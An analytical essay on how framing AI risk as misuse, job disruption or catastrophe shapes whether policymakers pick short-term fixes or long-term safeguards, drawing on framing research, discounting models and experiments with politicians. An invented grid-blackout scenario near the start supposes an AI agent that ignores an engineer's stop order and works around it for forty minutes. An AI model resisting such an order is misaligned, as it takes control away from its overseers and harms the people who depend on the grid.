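# How the framing of AI risk shapes policymakers' choice between short-term fixes and long-term safeguards

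## What counts as a frame, a short-term fix and a long-term safeguard?

In the study of politics and communication, framing means presenting a problem so that some of its features stand out and others recede. Artificial intelligence (AI) can be framed in many ways because it can do several very different kinds of harm. AI systems that write useful software can also write malicious software for criminals. They may take over work that people now do for a living, and some researchers fear that much more capable systems could escape human control altogether. A minister who hears mostly about criminals may favour different laws than one who hears mostly about jobs. Testing whether this happens, and whether it pushes governments towards quick remedies or lasting ones, requires definitions precise enough to check a speech or a statute against.

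### Frames

The most influential definition of framing comes from the communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that to frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example is the cold war frame in American news. In that frame, foreign civil wars were the problem, communist rebels were the cause, atheistic aggression was the moral charge, and American support for the other side was the remedy. A text need not contain all four elements. What is omitted is also part of the frame. Entman notes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news offered war now or sanctions first with war probably later, and left negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait outside the range of respectable options.

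Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, separates frames in communication, which are what a speaker stresses, from frames in thought, which are what a listener considers important. So a parliamentary record full of talk about cyberattacks shows what members chose to say, but it is weak evidence of how anyone came to think about AI.

Druckman also distinguishes two kinds of framing effect. Equivalence framing describes identical facts in different words. In the best-known experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told participants that a disease would kill 600 people and asked them to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. When the certain option was described as 200 people saved, 72% chose it. When the same outcome was described as 400 people dying, 78% took the gamble. Only the wording differed, so it caused the reversal,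 though the participants were not officials. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* also counts stating one quantity per day, per month or per year as equivalence framing. For AI, a 2% chance of disaster every year and an 18% chance over a decade are the same risk (if the years are independent), but the second figure might hold a minister's attention for longer.

Almost all framing of AI risk is emphasis framing, which stresses different aspects of a problem. Druckman cites a study in which people tended to support spending on the poor when the question stressed the chance to get ahead, and to oppose it when the question stressed higher taxes. A briefing on AI-assisted hacking and one on layoffs differ in the same way, since they contain different facts.

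Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016) object in *The End of Framing as we Know it* that when the content changes along with the presentation, nobody can tell a framing effect from ordinary persuasion, and that Entman's definition is too loose to be of practical use. If a legislator who has read about bioweapons votes differently from one who has read about lost jobs, she may simply have learned something. This is a real problem for psychology but a smaller one for policy, because lobbyists and advisers do choose which facts to bring to a minister, and it is worth knowing what follows from their choice. Still, the objection does show that a legislator is not necessarily irrational if a frame changes her mind, and Druckman, looking at citizens, also concludes that people mostly use frames competently.

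Entman's four elements cover both what is wrong and what to do about it, and researchers often measure the two separately. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, call them diagnostic and prognostic framing. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, apply the split to parliamentary speeches about AI and work, and call the second part a "response frame". In their scheme, a diagnosis presents AI as a threat or an opportunity. A response may be compensation for losses, training for workers, investment to speed adoption, or regulation of how firms deploy the technology.

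Benford and Snow report that a diagnosis tends to narrow the range of remedies that seem reasonable, though they treat this as an open empirical matter. This is a good reason to code diagnosis and remedy separately, because a researcher who coded them as a single frame would make the link true by definition and could not test it. People can also agree on a problem but disagree about its cause. Activists in the 1980s nuclear disarmament movement all feared nuclear war, but they disagreed over whether to blame runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or one of the superpowers.

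### Three ways of presenting AI risk

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for governments, sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Political argument cuts the subject up a little differently. The misuse frame presents AI risk as people using AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks, weapons or fake intimate images. The economic disruption frame presents it as lost jobs, worse work or unequal gains. The catastrophe frame presents it as harm on a vast scale, up to loss of human control or extinction, and it draws on more than one of the review's categories: Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction and biological weapons as malicious use. (There is also a competition frame, in which the danger is falling behind; *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*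 (2026) describes American AI politics as a winner-takes-all race.)

Frames are ways of presenting harms, and the same harm can fit more than one. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks. They listed "weapons and cyberattacks" separately from "dangerous capabilities", but acknowledged that an AI helping someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both.

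An invented incident shows how much the choice of frame can matter. A power company runs its regional grid at night with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and has cut its control-room shift from eleven people to two. An extortionist steals a contractor's password and tells an agent to switch off six substations, which it does. When an engineer orders the agent to stop, it treats her command as a fault and works around it for forty minutes while a city has no electricity.

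In the misuse frame, this is a crime. The extortionist is to blame, the interior ministry handles the case, and the obvious remedies are a police operation, heavier penalties and stricter login checks. Nobody needs to mention the missing engineers. The economic disruption frame begins months earlier, when the company dismissed nine people. Blame falls on management, or on the market that rewarded it, and the labour ministry proposes a minimum staffing rule and money for retraining. In the catastrophe frame, the extortionist is nearly irrelevant. The main concern is that a machine overrode an order to stop and that a more capable one might do far worse. Blame shifts to the developer, and the technology ministry or the prime minister's office asks for tests before release, a licensing system and reports of similar failures elsewhere.

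This is emphasis framing because all three accounts can be accurate. The example is neater than most real incidents, which seldom support every frame equally well. It illustrates what a frame makes easy to propose, but it is not evidence that ministers behave this way.

### Fixes and safeguards

Any frame can lead to either short-term fixes or long-term safeguards. The misuse frame, for example, could lead to a police raid next week or a ten-year programme to harden the grid. To find out whether a frame favours one kind of measure, researchers therefore have to classify measures without considering the frame that produced them. Three properties are enough for a first classification: how long the measure takes to start working, how long it stays useful, and whether its costs come before its benefits. An outsider could estimate each of these from a law and its budget.

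A short-term fix takes effect within months against a harm people can already see, so its benefits and burdens arrive at about the same time. A long-term safeguard imposes burdens now and has to keep reducing harm for years, including harm nobody has seen yet. The table applies these definitions to typical versions of five measures. The entries are rough judgements, and the details of a particular statute could change any of them.

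| Measure | Starts to work | Stays useful | Costs and benefits | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown rule: platforms must remove a fake intimate image soon after a complaint | Within months | Years, one image at a time | Arrive together | Fix |
| Retraining grant for workers who have lost their jobs | After a year or so | Until the money runs out or the skill dates | Costs first | Neither |
| Incident-reporting duty for AI companies | First reports within months, patterns after years | Years | Costs first | Safeguard |
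| Annual audit of AI developers | After the first yearly cycle | Years, if the criteria keep up with the technology | Costs first | Safeguard |
| Licensing regime for the most capable systems | After several years | Until repeal | Costs first | Safeguard |

The takedown rule counts as a short-term fix, even though it may stay in force for decades, because it works fast, brings its benefits at once and acts on images that already exist. The incident-reporting duty is a long-term safeguard. Reports may arrive within months, but most of their benefit comes only once a regulator has enough of them to see a pattern.

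The retraining grant is hard to classify. Like a safeguard, its costs come before its benefits, because people have to finish a course before they can find work through it. But like a short-term fix, it responds to layoffs that have already happened and ends when its funding does, and the new skill may lose its value if AI reaches that occupation too. The classification matters because the same data could easily show that the economic disruption frame favours the long term if retraining counts as a safeguard, and could show the reverse if it counts as a fix.

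### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Sorting by harm would be simpler, with short-term fixes for near-term harms and long-term safeguards for long-term risks. Much writing on AI pairs the terms roughly this way. Several experts in a European panel study, *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), said that near to mid-term societal risks concerned them more than the "long-term existential risk narrative", and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* classes catastrophic threats as longer-term risks.

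Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, find that researchers use "near-term" and "long-term" to describe four different things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. An issue can be near-term in one of these senses and long-term in another. For instance, injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could leave inequalities that last a very long time. Combining these senses also leads to replies that don't address the original argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. As two critics of Etzioni pointed out, Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI coming soon.

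Forecasts don't fit the pairing either. The panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by late 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. Those percentages are a weak guide to the actual risk, because they summarise belief and because "catastrophic" could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions gave between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The date matters more here, since five years is about the length of one parliament. The risk of inequality and unemployment, supposedly a near-term worry, was also among the five that stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed pragmatic mitigations.

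Job loss may be slow. Bengio and colleagues found no effect of AI on overall employment in the early evidence, with some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing, and reported that economists disagree about what comes next. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) argues that job automation and other nominally near-term effects may grow more disruptive as AI improves. *Astra* (2026), an Indian white paper, lists economy-wide labour displacement among its speculative risks, next to the existential ones. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) says "near term" is also inaccurate for bias and discrimination, because they will be around for the foreseeable future, and that the phrase can make people who care about them sound myopic.

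### Urgency and planning horizon

"Short-term" can also describe either acting soon or considering only the near future, and the two are easy to confuse. Urgency is how soon a policymaker thinks she must act, while her planning horizon is how far ahead she considers the benefits and harms of her options. Both differ from severity, which is how bad the threat is. Benford and Snow report that activists in the American disarmament movement used one vocabulary for the severity of the threat and another for how quickly people had to respond.

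Bengio and colleagues' "evidence dilemma" is mainly about urgency, meaning how soon to act. A government that acts on AI too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. A government that decides to act now still has to decide how many years of future effects to consider.

Suppose, using invented figures, that after the blackout the government can pass only one of two bills. Stricter login checks cost €2 million a year and prevent €5 million of harm a year from the start. Licensing for AI agents that run infrastructure costs €10 million a year and prevents nothing for three years, then €25 million of harm every year. After four years, the login checks have a net benefit of €12 million, while licensing has a net loss of €15 million. After eight years, the login checks have a net benefit of €24 million and licensing €45 million.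 A minister who counts four years would therefore pick the login checks, and one who counts eight would pick licensing. A warning that another attack could come within weeks might hurry them both, but they would still choose differently unless it also changed how many years they count or what they expect each bill to prevent.

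## How could a frame change what a policymaker decides?

A warning about AI could change what a minister expects each bill to prevent, or how many years of effects she considers. It could also change the law without changing her expectations, for instance by convincing the prime minister that AI belongs to a different department. Political scientists have described four ways the framing of a problem could affect a government's decision: through blame, the choice of institution, proposals that already exist, and the size, probability and date that policymakers attach to a loss. Most of this work is based on histories of American policy, and none of it concerns AI. It explains how a frame could influence policymakers, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

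### Blame and remedies

The political scientist Deborah Stone argued in "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989) that a bad condition becomes a public problem only once people believe that humans caused it and can change it. For example, people see a water shortage as bad luck until somebody shows that the water company let its pipes leak.

Stone sorts these causal stories into four kinds. In an accidental story, nobody is at fault, and the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* gives the example of a hurricane. In an intentional story, somebody knowingly caused the harm, as in the chapter's example of a company that chose profit over controlling its pollution. In an inadvertent story, people act on purpose but cause harm they did not intend. In a mechanical story, the harm comes through a machine, or through people who carry out someone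 else's design as a machine would.

The misuse frame is nearly always an intentional story, and criminal law is the obvious response to it. The economic disruption frame is less settled. A finance minister may describe layoffs at a translation agency as part of technological progress, which nobody chose, and offer the translators compensation. Their union may describe the same layoffs as a decision by managers who kept the savings, and ask for rules on how firms use AI. So knowing only that a politician talks about AI and jobs isn't enough to predict her remedy. The catastrophe frame can also lead to different responses. If developers are carelessly building systems they can't control, a government can test and license those systems, but if superhuman AI is coming whatever anyone does, a law can do little except prepare for the worst.

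Weiss (1989), in *The powers of problem definition*, describes a case in which policymakers changed whom they blamed for a problem while the facts barely changed. From the 1930s to 1974, most policymakers in Washington accepted that federal officials needed a great deal of information from citizens and firms. They considered the paperwork burden unreasonable only when two agencies asked for the same thing, and they blamed poor coordination. Their remedy was a central office that checked for duplicates and approved nearly every form. After 1974, Presidents Ford and Carter, a few members of Congress and a federal commission blamed the officials, who benefited from the information while the public bore the burden of providing it. This led to different remedies, including an annual limit on the hours each agency could make the public spend on its forms. Congress wrote much of this into the Paperwork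 Reduction Act of 1980.

Politicians took up the cause of reducing paperwork just as the time people spent on agencies' forms was falling, from 168 million hours in 1973 to 122 million in 1974. Agencies had issued about 5,000 approved forms a year for 35 years, and no crisis prompted the politicians' interest. This is fairly good evidence that policymakers can change their remedies without a change in the underlying problem.

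The case is weaker evidence that the new definition caused the change. Vietnam and Watergate had made distrust of government popular, which Weiss thinks is partly why the reformers succeeded. With only one case, nobody can say what that distrust would have produced under the old definition. The new policies also took four to seven years to follow, even though almost nobody opposed them, so a study that looked for effects only within the first year would have missed most of these policies. Rochefort and Cobb (1993) argue in *Problem Definition, Agenda Access, and Policy Choice* that problem definition matters from the raising of an issue to the passing of a law, but they also call it an immature analytic construct.

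### Who owns the problem

A minister can only use the powers her department has. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call the way people understand and discuss a policy its "image", and they call an institution with the authority to decide the policy a "venue". As long as a subject seems technical and dull, a small group of specialists can keep it in one committee. If critics give it a new image, other committees, agencies or courts can claim authority over part of it. These institutions bring in new participants, who may then change the image further.

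Baumgartner and Jones use this to explain why American policy often changes very little for years and then a great deal, a pattern called punctuated equilibrium. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* describes the same institutions producing both many small adjustments and some radical departures. In the mid-1970s, for example, the established arrangements for tobacco, pesticides, trucking, nuclear power and several other fields collapsed or changed radically. Robinson (2016), in *Cultural Change and Policy Images in Policy Subsystems*, takes the shared timing as a clue that attitudes to risk and cultural worldviews may have played a part. If so, campaigners who reframed a single field may deserve less credit than that field's history alone would suggest.

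Which ministry is responsible for AI could affect how far ahead a government plans, even if no minister changes her mind. Suppose a prime minister gives AI to the interior ministry after a wave of fraud. The ministry has police officers and criminal lawyers, and the opposition will judge its minister by this year's crime figures. She may read a convincing report on loss of control over AI, but she has no staff who can test an AI model and no budget to hire any. A technology regulator with a ten-year mandate could read the same report and start work on a testing programme.

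An assignment like this can also outlast the speech that led to it. In the paperwork case, the president's budget office gained control over what other agencies could ask, and the tax authority lost its exemption. Ronald Reagan inherited both changes when he took office a month after the act passed.

But institutions also choose frames. A labour committee will usually describe AI as a question about jobs, because it has authority over jobs. If a researcher finds that labour committees use the economic disruption frame and propose retraining, AI may have been assigned to those committees because it was framed that way, or the committees may have adopted the frame because they were already handling AI.

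### Proposals that are already waiting

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon observed that people often have a solution before they have a problem to attach it to. He describes three "streams" that run largely independently: the problems that officials notice, the proposals that specialists develop, and political events such as elections. Occasionally, perhaps after an accident or a change of government, a window opens when politicians are willing to listen, and advocates whom Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs can join a proposal to a problem.

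A frame affects the decision by making some of the proposals already drafted look like solutions. After the hypothetical blackout, the misuse frame would help an official who had a draft cybercrime bill, and the catastrophe frame would help whoever had drafted a licensing scheme. The minister could choose licensing even if she had never thought about it before, and she may not think about it for long.

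The paperwork reformers' commission published 36 reports with 770 recommendations, some as specific as letting a mayor certify once a year that a city had met the conditions of its federal grants. When Carter came to office after campaigning against big government, he told his budget office to carry out the recommendations and asked for progress reports every six months.

A brief window to pass legislation favours whatever has already been drafted. Short-term fixes are usually quicker to draft, since a takedown rule needs less preparation than a licensing regime. But if specialists have already drafted a long-term safeguard, a few weeks of alarm could be enough to pass a law that lasts for decades. Comparing countries could test this explanation. If warnings of catastrophe led to licensing only where a draft already existed, the drafts would explain more of the difference between countries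 than any effect of the warnings on how far ahead ministers plan.

### The size, probability and date of a loss

A frame can also change what a policymaker thinks she stands to lose. A long-term safeguard is close to what Jacobs (2004), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Timing*, calls a policy investment: a choice that costs society something now and builds up a resource, such as a pension fund or a forest, for a later purpose. On the standard rational model, a government should invest when the benefits are worth more than the costs after it has discounted both for delay. For a measure with a single cost at the start, its value is

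$$V = \sum_t \delta^t \, p_t L_t - c$$

where $c$ is the cost now, $L_t$ is the size of the loss that threatens in year $t$, $p_t$ is how far the measure cuts the probability of that loss, and $\delta$ is the discount factor. The discount factor replaces the sharp cut-off of a four-year or eight-year horizon with a gradual decline. At 0.9, a benefit ten years away counts for 35% of its full value. At 0.7 it counts for about 3%.

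A politician may act as if she had a low discount factor even though she cares about the future. Jacobs points out that if voters judge a government by how well off they are on election day, a government in a close race has no reason to make an investment whose benefits take longer than one term to arrive. This holds even if the voters don't discount the future at all. Real governments do make such investments, so this model is incomplete. Researchers have also measured how politicians choose between quick and lasting options, but an example with invented numbers is enough to show how a frame might affect the choice.

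Suppose a fix costs 1 and avoids a loss of 3 in year 1, while a safeguard costs 5 and avoids a loss of 2 in every year from 5 to 14. At a discount factor of 0.9, the fix is worth 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7. The weights for years 5 to 14 add up to 3.85, so the safeguard is worth more, at 2 × 3.85 − 5 = 2.7. At a discount factor of 0.7, those weights add up to only 0.54, so the safeguard is worth 2 × 0.54 − 5 = −3.9, while the fix is worth 3 × 0.7 − 1 = 1.1.

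| What the safeguard avoids | Discount factor | Value of fix | Value of safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a year, years 5 to 14 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 a year, years 5 to 14 | 0.7 | 1.1 | −3.9 |
| 10 a year, years 5 to 14 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 a year, years 2 to 11 | 0.7 | 1.1 | −1.8 |
| 10 a year, years 2 to 11 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 10.9 |

The rows with 10 a year represent a catastrophe frame, in which the minister believes that the safeguard removes a 1% chance, every year, of a loss of 1,000. This makes the safeguard five times as useful as before, but the impatient minister still prefers the fix. She also prefers the fix if the benefits start in year 2 but the loss is no larger. When both change, she prefers the safeguard by a wide margin, because the formula multiplies the effects of size and date. On these numbers, a speaker who wants a politician with a short horizon to choose a safeguard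 has to convince her that the danger is both near and enormous.

The third row is close, however. If the safeguard removed a chance of 1.2% a year instead of 1%, it would be worth 1.5 and would beat the fix. Nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster that precisely. Jacobs distinguishes weak uncertainty, in which people can put odds on the outcomes, from strong uncertainty, in which they know too little to do so, and argues that decisions about the distant future usually involve the strong kind. If that is right, the formula describes poorly how ministers think, and a frame may largely determine the probability they would put into it.

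Doubts about whether a safeguard will work matter as much as beliefs about the danger. In Jacobs's example, a policy that depends on three steps, each with a 75% chance of success, has a 42% chance of working. Those odds reduce the safeguard's value in the first row of the table from 2.7 to −1.8, even for a patient minister, while a fix that needs only one such step is still worth 1.0. A later government could also repeal the safeguard before its benefits arrive, which would lower its expected value further. Advocates who describe only the catastrophe may be neglecting the minister's doubts about whether the safeguard will work, which are what they would need to address to change her mind.

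Jacobs suggests that people rely on shortcuts instead of calculating. One is the availability heuristic, in which they judge how likely something is by how easily they can recall or imagine it. In the 1950s, West German ministers considered building up a large pension fund. Inflation had destroyed the value of two earlier funds, and the Nazi government had also drawn on one to pay for rearmament. In internal discussions, the ministers dwelt on these dangers and gave little attention to the rising contributions that a system without a fund might need, which Germans had not yet experienced dramatically. They decided against a major fund, and by the 1990s contributions had risen sharply.

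This is a single case, but the evidence comes from what policymakers said in private. It suggests that the catastrophe frame is at a disadvantage, because no minister can remember a vast loss of control over an AI system. A vivid scenario might partly offset this, because events seem more likely when they are easy to imagine.

Making the danger seem near can also work against the safeguard. The last row of the table assumes that the safeguard can be running by year 2. Suppose instead that it takes four years to build, and that the frame has convinced the minister that the only dangerous period will come in year 2 and then pass. The safeguard would arrive too late to prevent anything, so it would be worth −5 at any discount factor. A temporary ban on the riskiest uses of AI, which costs 3 and cuts the chance of losing 1,000 in year 2 by one percentage point, would be worth 5.1 to the patient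 minister and 1.9 to the impatient one. Both would choose the ban, and they would be right to do so if their beliefs about the danger were correct.

Most warnings about AI don't describe a temporary danger, and a late safeguard still has some value if the danger continues. But believing in a catastrophe that would end everything can also shorten a policymaker's horizon. Suppose a minister with a discount factor of 0.9 comes to believe that such a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening each year, and that neither measure affects that chance. She should now weight each year by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because she may not be there to benefit. The value of the ordinary safeguard in the first row falls from 2.7 to −1.8, while that of the fix falls only from 1.7 to 1.4. A speech intended to make her think about the next twenty years could therefore give her a good reason to choose the short-term fix.

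### Do politicians choose the frame to fit the solution?

All four routes assume that the frame influences the decision, and the main objection is that politicians often choose a policy first and then a frame to support it. A senator who has long wanted to regulate technology companies can talk about fraud in March, jobs in June and human extinction in September, and propose the same bill each time. Anyone who counted her speeches would find frames and remedies together, although none of the frames had influenced her. The public policy scholars Crow and Jones describe policy actors as using narratives to achieve goals they already have.

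In the paperwork case, the commission already had the task of minimising paperwork when its staff went looking for a number to measure the burden. They had the number of forms, but it was not exciting enough, so they tried the number of sheets of paper and then the height of the stack. Finally they arrived at a cost of more than $100 billion a year. Politicians repeated that figure often, although, as Weiss remarks, nobody knew what all that paperwork was.

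Yet a frame that a speaker uses only as a tool may still affect the people who hear it. Officials who stood to lose from the reform accepted its aim and asked only for exceptions. The Central Intelligence Agency, for example, told Congress that it fully supported the objectives, then objected to several provisions. The frame seems to have influenced these officials, though they may simply have seen that the president's side was winning and chosen their words accordingly.

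*Process Tracing and Ideational Theories* (Jacobs, 2011) explains why the two directions are hard to separate. Voters tend to elect politicians who share their outlook, so a politician would usually vote the same way whether she followed her sincere beliefs or her electoral interests. Circumstances also change ideas and incentives together. Mikhail Gorbachev may have sought cooperation with the West because he had new ideas about security, or because the Soviet Union was economically weak and facing a Western arms build-up. That weakness would also have made the new ideas more convincing.

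Jacobs warns against relying on the reasons politicians give when they make a decision, and recommends studying the sequence of events, the flow of information and institutional routines over a longer period. For AI, dated drafts would be a good starting point. If a legislator's office wrote a licensing bill before she had heard any warnings of catastrophe, those warnings did not produce the bill. If the warnings came first, the order is less conclusive, because she may have wanted licensing for years and been waiting for an excuse. Stronger evidence of influence would be that she changed her remedy after a new briefing while her party, donors and voters still wanted the old one. Private papers also help because people have less reason to say things for show in them, although colleagues try to persuade one another in private too.

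The most direct test is to assign the frame at random. If researchers give one group of legislators a briefing on misuse and another a briefing on catastrophe, the two groups should hold similar views beforehand, on average, so a reliable difference in their choices must come from the briefings. Such an experiment can show that a frame is able to change a legislator's choice, but not how often this happens in office, where legislators have some say in which briefings they read and can ignore those that don't suit them.

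## When do elected politicians choose the lasting option over the quick one?

In experiments, political scientists have asked elected politicians about diseases, bridges and power plants, but not about AI. The politicians were roughly as sensitive to wording as other people. In a survey of Canadian local politicians, most preferred a lasting project to a quick repair, but fewer did after reading more about the disruption the lasting project would cause.

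### Politicians and the wording of a risk

*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) repeated Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment with serving members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel. *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* gives the results for 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens. Among the politicians, 41% chose the gamble over the certain outcome when the text described lives saved, and 80% did when it described deaths. The share of citizens choosing the gamble rose from 36% to 71%.

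The politicians were randomly assigned a version to read, so the wording caused the change. The politicians moved by 39 points and the citizens by 35, but with so few politicians this gap could easily be noise. The Israeli result is also weak on its own because only 29 Knesset members took part.

Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, tested whether Dutch members of parliament follow prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and take more risks to avoid losses. The politicians behaved as the theory predicts, but somewhat less strongly than other people. *How politicians make decisions under risk* reports the same pattern in a comparison with students, while *In a league of their own* finds little difference between Dutch local politicians and students. So experience in office makes politicians only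 slightly less susceptible to this kind of framing, if at all.

Linde and Vis also found that votes seemed to matter more than policy in setting the politicians' reference point. A minister might therefore see an AI licensing law as a loss if she expects her party to lose votes over it, even if the law would prevent a great deal of harm.

Sheffer and colleagues also asked 377 politicians to choose between two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% budget deficit and the other with 5% of each. When the 3% plan was presented as the status quo, 69% chose it, but only 34% did when the 5% plan was presented that way. Changing course can have drawbacks of its own, so this isn't pure equivalence framing, but the label was enough to reverse the majority. In a third task, 84% of politicians voted to put another $100 million into a loan programme that had earned back less than promised, compared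 with 71% of citizens. Both tendencies may help a long-term safeguard once it exists, but the preference for the status quo would work against it while it is only a proposal.

In a separate task, Sheffer and colleagues asked politicians and citizens to choose between $10 million for a community centre within six months and a larger sum after two years. The larger sum rose in steps from $11 million to $25 million, and the researchers recorded the first amount for which each person would wait. The average was $14.31 million for politicians and $14.63 million for citizens. Mentioning an election raised the politicians' average by about $0.65 million, which was too little to rule out chance.

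The averages give little support to the description of politicians' time preferences as "distinct" in the study's abstract. Politicians and citizens had identical averages in Belgium, while Canadian politicians appeared somewhat more patient than Canadian citizens and Israeli politicians somewhat less patient than Israeli citizens. The two groups differed more clearly in consistency. About 30% of the politicians and half of the citizens gave inconsistent answers, and the averages exclude these respondents.

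If a centre with 1.43 times the money is 1.43 times as good, waiting the extra year and a half for $14.31 million implies an annual discount factor of about 0.79. The true figure is probably a little higher, because a politician who would have waited for $12.5 million could only be recorded at $14 million. At 0.79, a politician would reject the ordinary safeguard in the earlier example, whose benefits began in year 5.

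### Ten years or sixty

*Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters* (Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas, 2023) reports a survey of Canadian mayors and councillors, who were much more patient than that. More than 1,500 of them took part over three years, and many answered more than once, for a total of 2,456 responses.

Each politician imagined that the council had to vote on what to do about a busy bridge in her municipality that was in very poor repair. Emergency repairs would extend its life by ten years. A new, larger bridge would take five years to build and last at least sixty. The repairs are a short-term fix, while the new bridge resembles a long-term safeguard because residents have to put up with years of detours before they benefit.

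A majority chose the new bridge in every year of the survey. Suppose a politician counts only the years in which residents have a usable bridge, which are years 1 to 10 with the repairs and years 6 to 65 with the new bridge. She would need a discount factor above about 0.91 to prefer the new bridge, far higher than the 0.79 from the community centre task. This calculation ignores the new bridge's extra capacity and the price of each plan, which the survey didn't state, and the two studies involved different politicians. Even so, a gap this large suggests that politicians don't apply the same discount factor to every problem. If their patience depends on the problem, the way someone presents it can influence their patience more.

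After the first year, the researchers rewrote the question to make the short-run pain of the new bridge more vivid.

| | 2020 wording | 2021 and 2022 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency repairs | Four months of night closures and fewer lanes | Ten weeks of night closures and fewer lanes, with little congestion |
| New bridge | Re-routed traffic, more congestion and longer commutes | Demolition of the old bridge, a long detour, serious congestion and frustrated residents |
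| Construction time of the new bridge | Five years | Five years |
| Service life | 10 years for the repairs, at least 60 for the new bridge | The same |

Support for the new bridge fell by about 12 percentage points. It fell by 11 points in an analysis that compared politicians with their own earlier answers, so a change in who took part can't explain the drop.

This looks like an effect of emphasis framing, but the researchers did not assign the two wordings at random. Everyone surveyed in 2020 read the first version and everyone surveyed later read the second, so some other change between the surveys could explain the result. A steady drift away from large projects seems unlikely, because support stayed level from 2021 to 2022. A single shock between the first two surveys, such as a worse outlook for municipal budgets, is harder to rule out. The second version also described the repairs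 as faster and less disruptive than the first did. Some of the politicians who changed sides may have done so because the quick option had improved, but these data don't show how many.

In 2022, Sheffer and colleagues also asked the politicians whether voters think about the short term or the long term. On a scale from 0 to 10, 48% placed voters on the short-term side, 35% on the long-term side and 17% in the middle. Politicians who thought voters short-sighted were 16 points less likely to choose the new bridge than those who thought them patient. This gap was larger than the one between the two wordings.

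This association may not be causal, because a councillor who likes ambitious projects may have persuaded herself that her voters like them too. The link remained when the researchers accounted for how each politician had voted on the bridge in earlier years. That makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since some other belief about voters could explain both answers.

Politicians who thought voters short-sighted also seemed to react more to the harsher wording. Their support for the new bridge fell by 13 points, compared with 8 among those who thought voters patient. A politician would plausibly worry more about angry commuters if she expected them to remember only the detour. But the difference between 13 and 8 could be due to chance, so it justifies little more than another experiment.

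Sheffer and colleagues found no detectable effect of how close the election was on whether politicians chose the quick repairs or the new bridge. This is the most surprising result, because politicians facing voters soon had an obvious reason to choose the repairs. The repairs would always be finished before the next election, and the bridge only after it. Canadian local politicians usually win re-election, so they may worry less about losing. They may also believe that voters like new bridges. And since the researchers measured the distance to an election in years, they could have missed a shift toward repairs in the final weeks.

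### Who pays, and what voters can see

Cronert and Nyman (2023), in *Do voters' biases impede future‐oriented policy‐making?*, surveyed Swedish local councillors and randomised the costs. They invited nearly all of the country's councillors, and about a third (3,925) replied. The main experiment used the answers of 1,832 who belonged to governing coalitions.

These councillors considered a new thermal power plant that would be cleaner than the old one and, according to an official investigation, worth more over its lifetime than it cost. Half of them read that the municipality would have to raise taxes or cut spending temporarily to build it. The other half read that the municipality would have to postpone possible tax cuts and spending increases. On a scale from −2 (very unlikely to support the plant) to +2 (very likely), average support in the first group was below zero and 0.48 lower than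 in the second.

Cronert and Nyman connect this to the endowment effect, people's tendency to resist giving up something they have more than forgoing an equivalent gain. The two versions are not quite identical, because a council that raises taxes has to pass an unpopular measure, while one that postpones a tax cut may not have to do anything. It is still unclear whether the politicians were thinking of voters' feelings, their own feelings or the administrative trouble. Still, the result suggests that a government would find it easier to pay for an AI testing body from next year's budget growth than from a new tax, even if the sums were the same.

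Twenty years of municipal accounts are consistent with the experiment. Councils invested 7% to 17% more in years after a surplus than in years after a deficit, depending on how Cronert and Nyman made the comparison. Surpluses don't occur at random, so the accounts are weaker evidence of cause than the experiment, but they suggest that the survey answers bear some relation to real spending.

Politicians may not like to admit that they care about elections, so Cronert and Nyman also used a list experiment. They described a proposed bicycle path and asked councillors how many circumstances on a list would make them less willing to support it, without asking which ones. Half saw four circumstances, such as a petition by critical motorists. The other half saw the same four and a fifth, that construction would not begin until after the next election. The average count was 0.175 higher in the second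 group, which implies that the delay would make about 17% of councillors less willing to support the path. The effect was more than three times as large among councillors who thought their party had roughly an even chance of staying in power as among those who felt certain it would stay.

This only partly conflicts with the Canadian result. The bridge survey tested whether politicians become more short-sighted as an election approaches, while the bicycle path study tested whether they want something to show voters by election day. An electorally secure politician can ignore both concerns, but an insecure one may still support a project that takes a decade if voters can see construction under way before the election.

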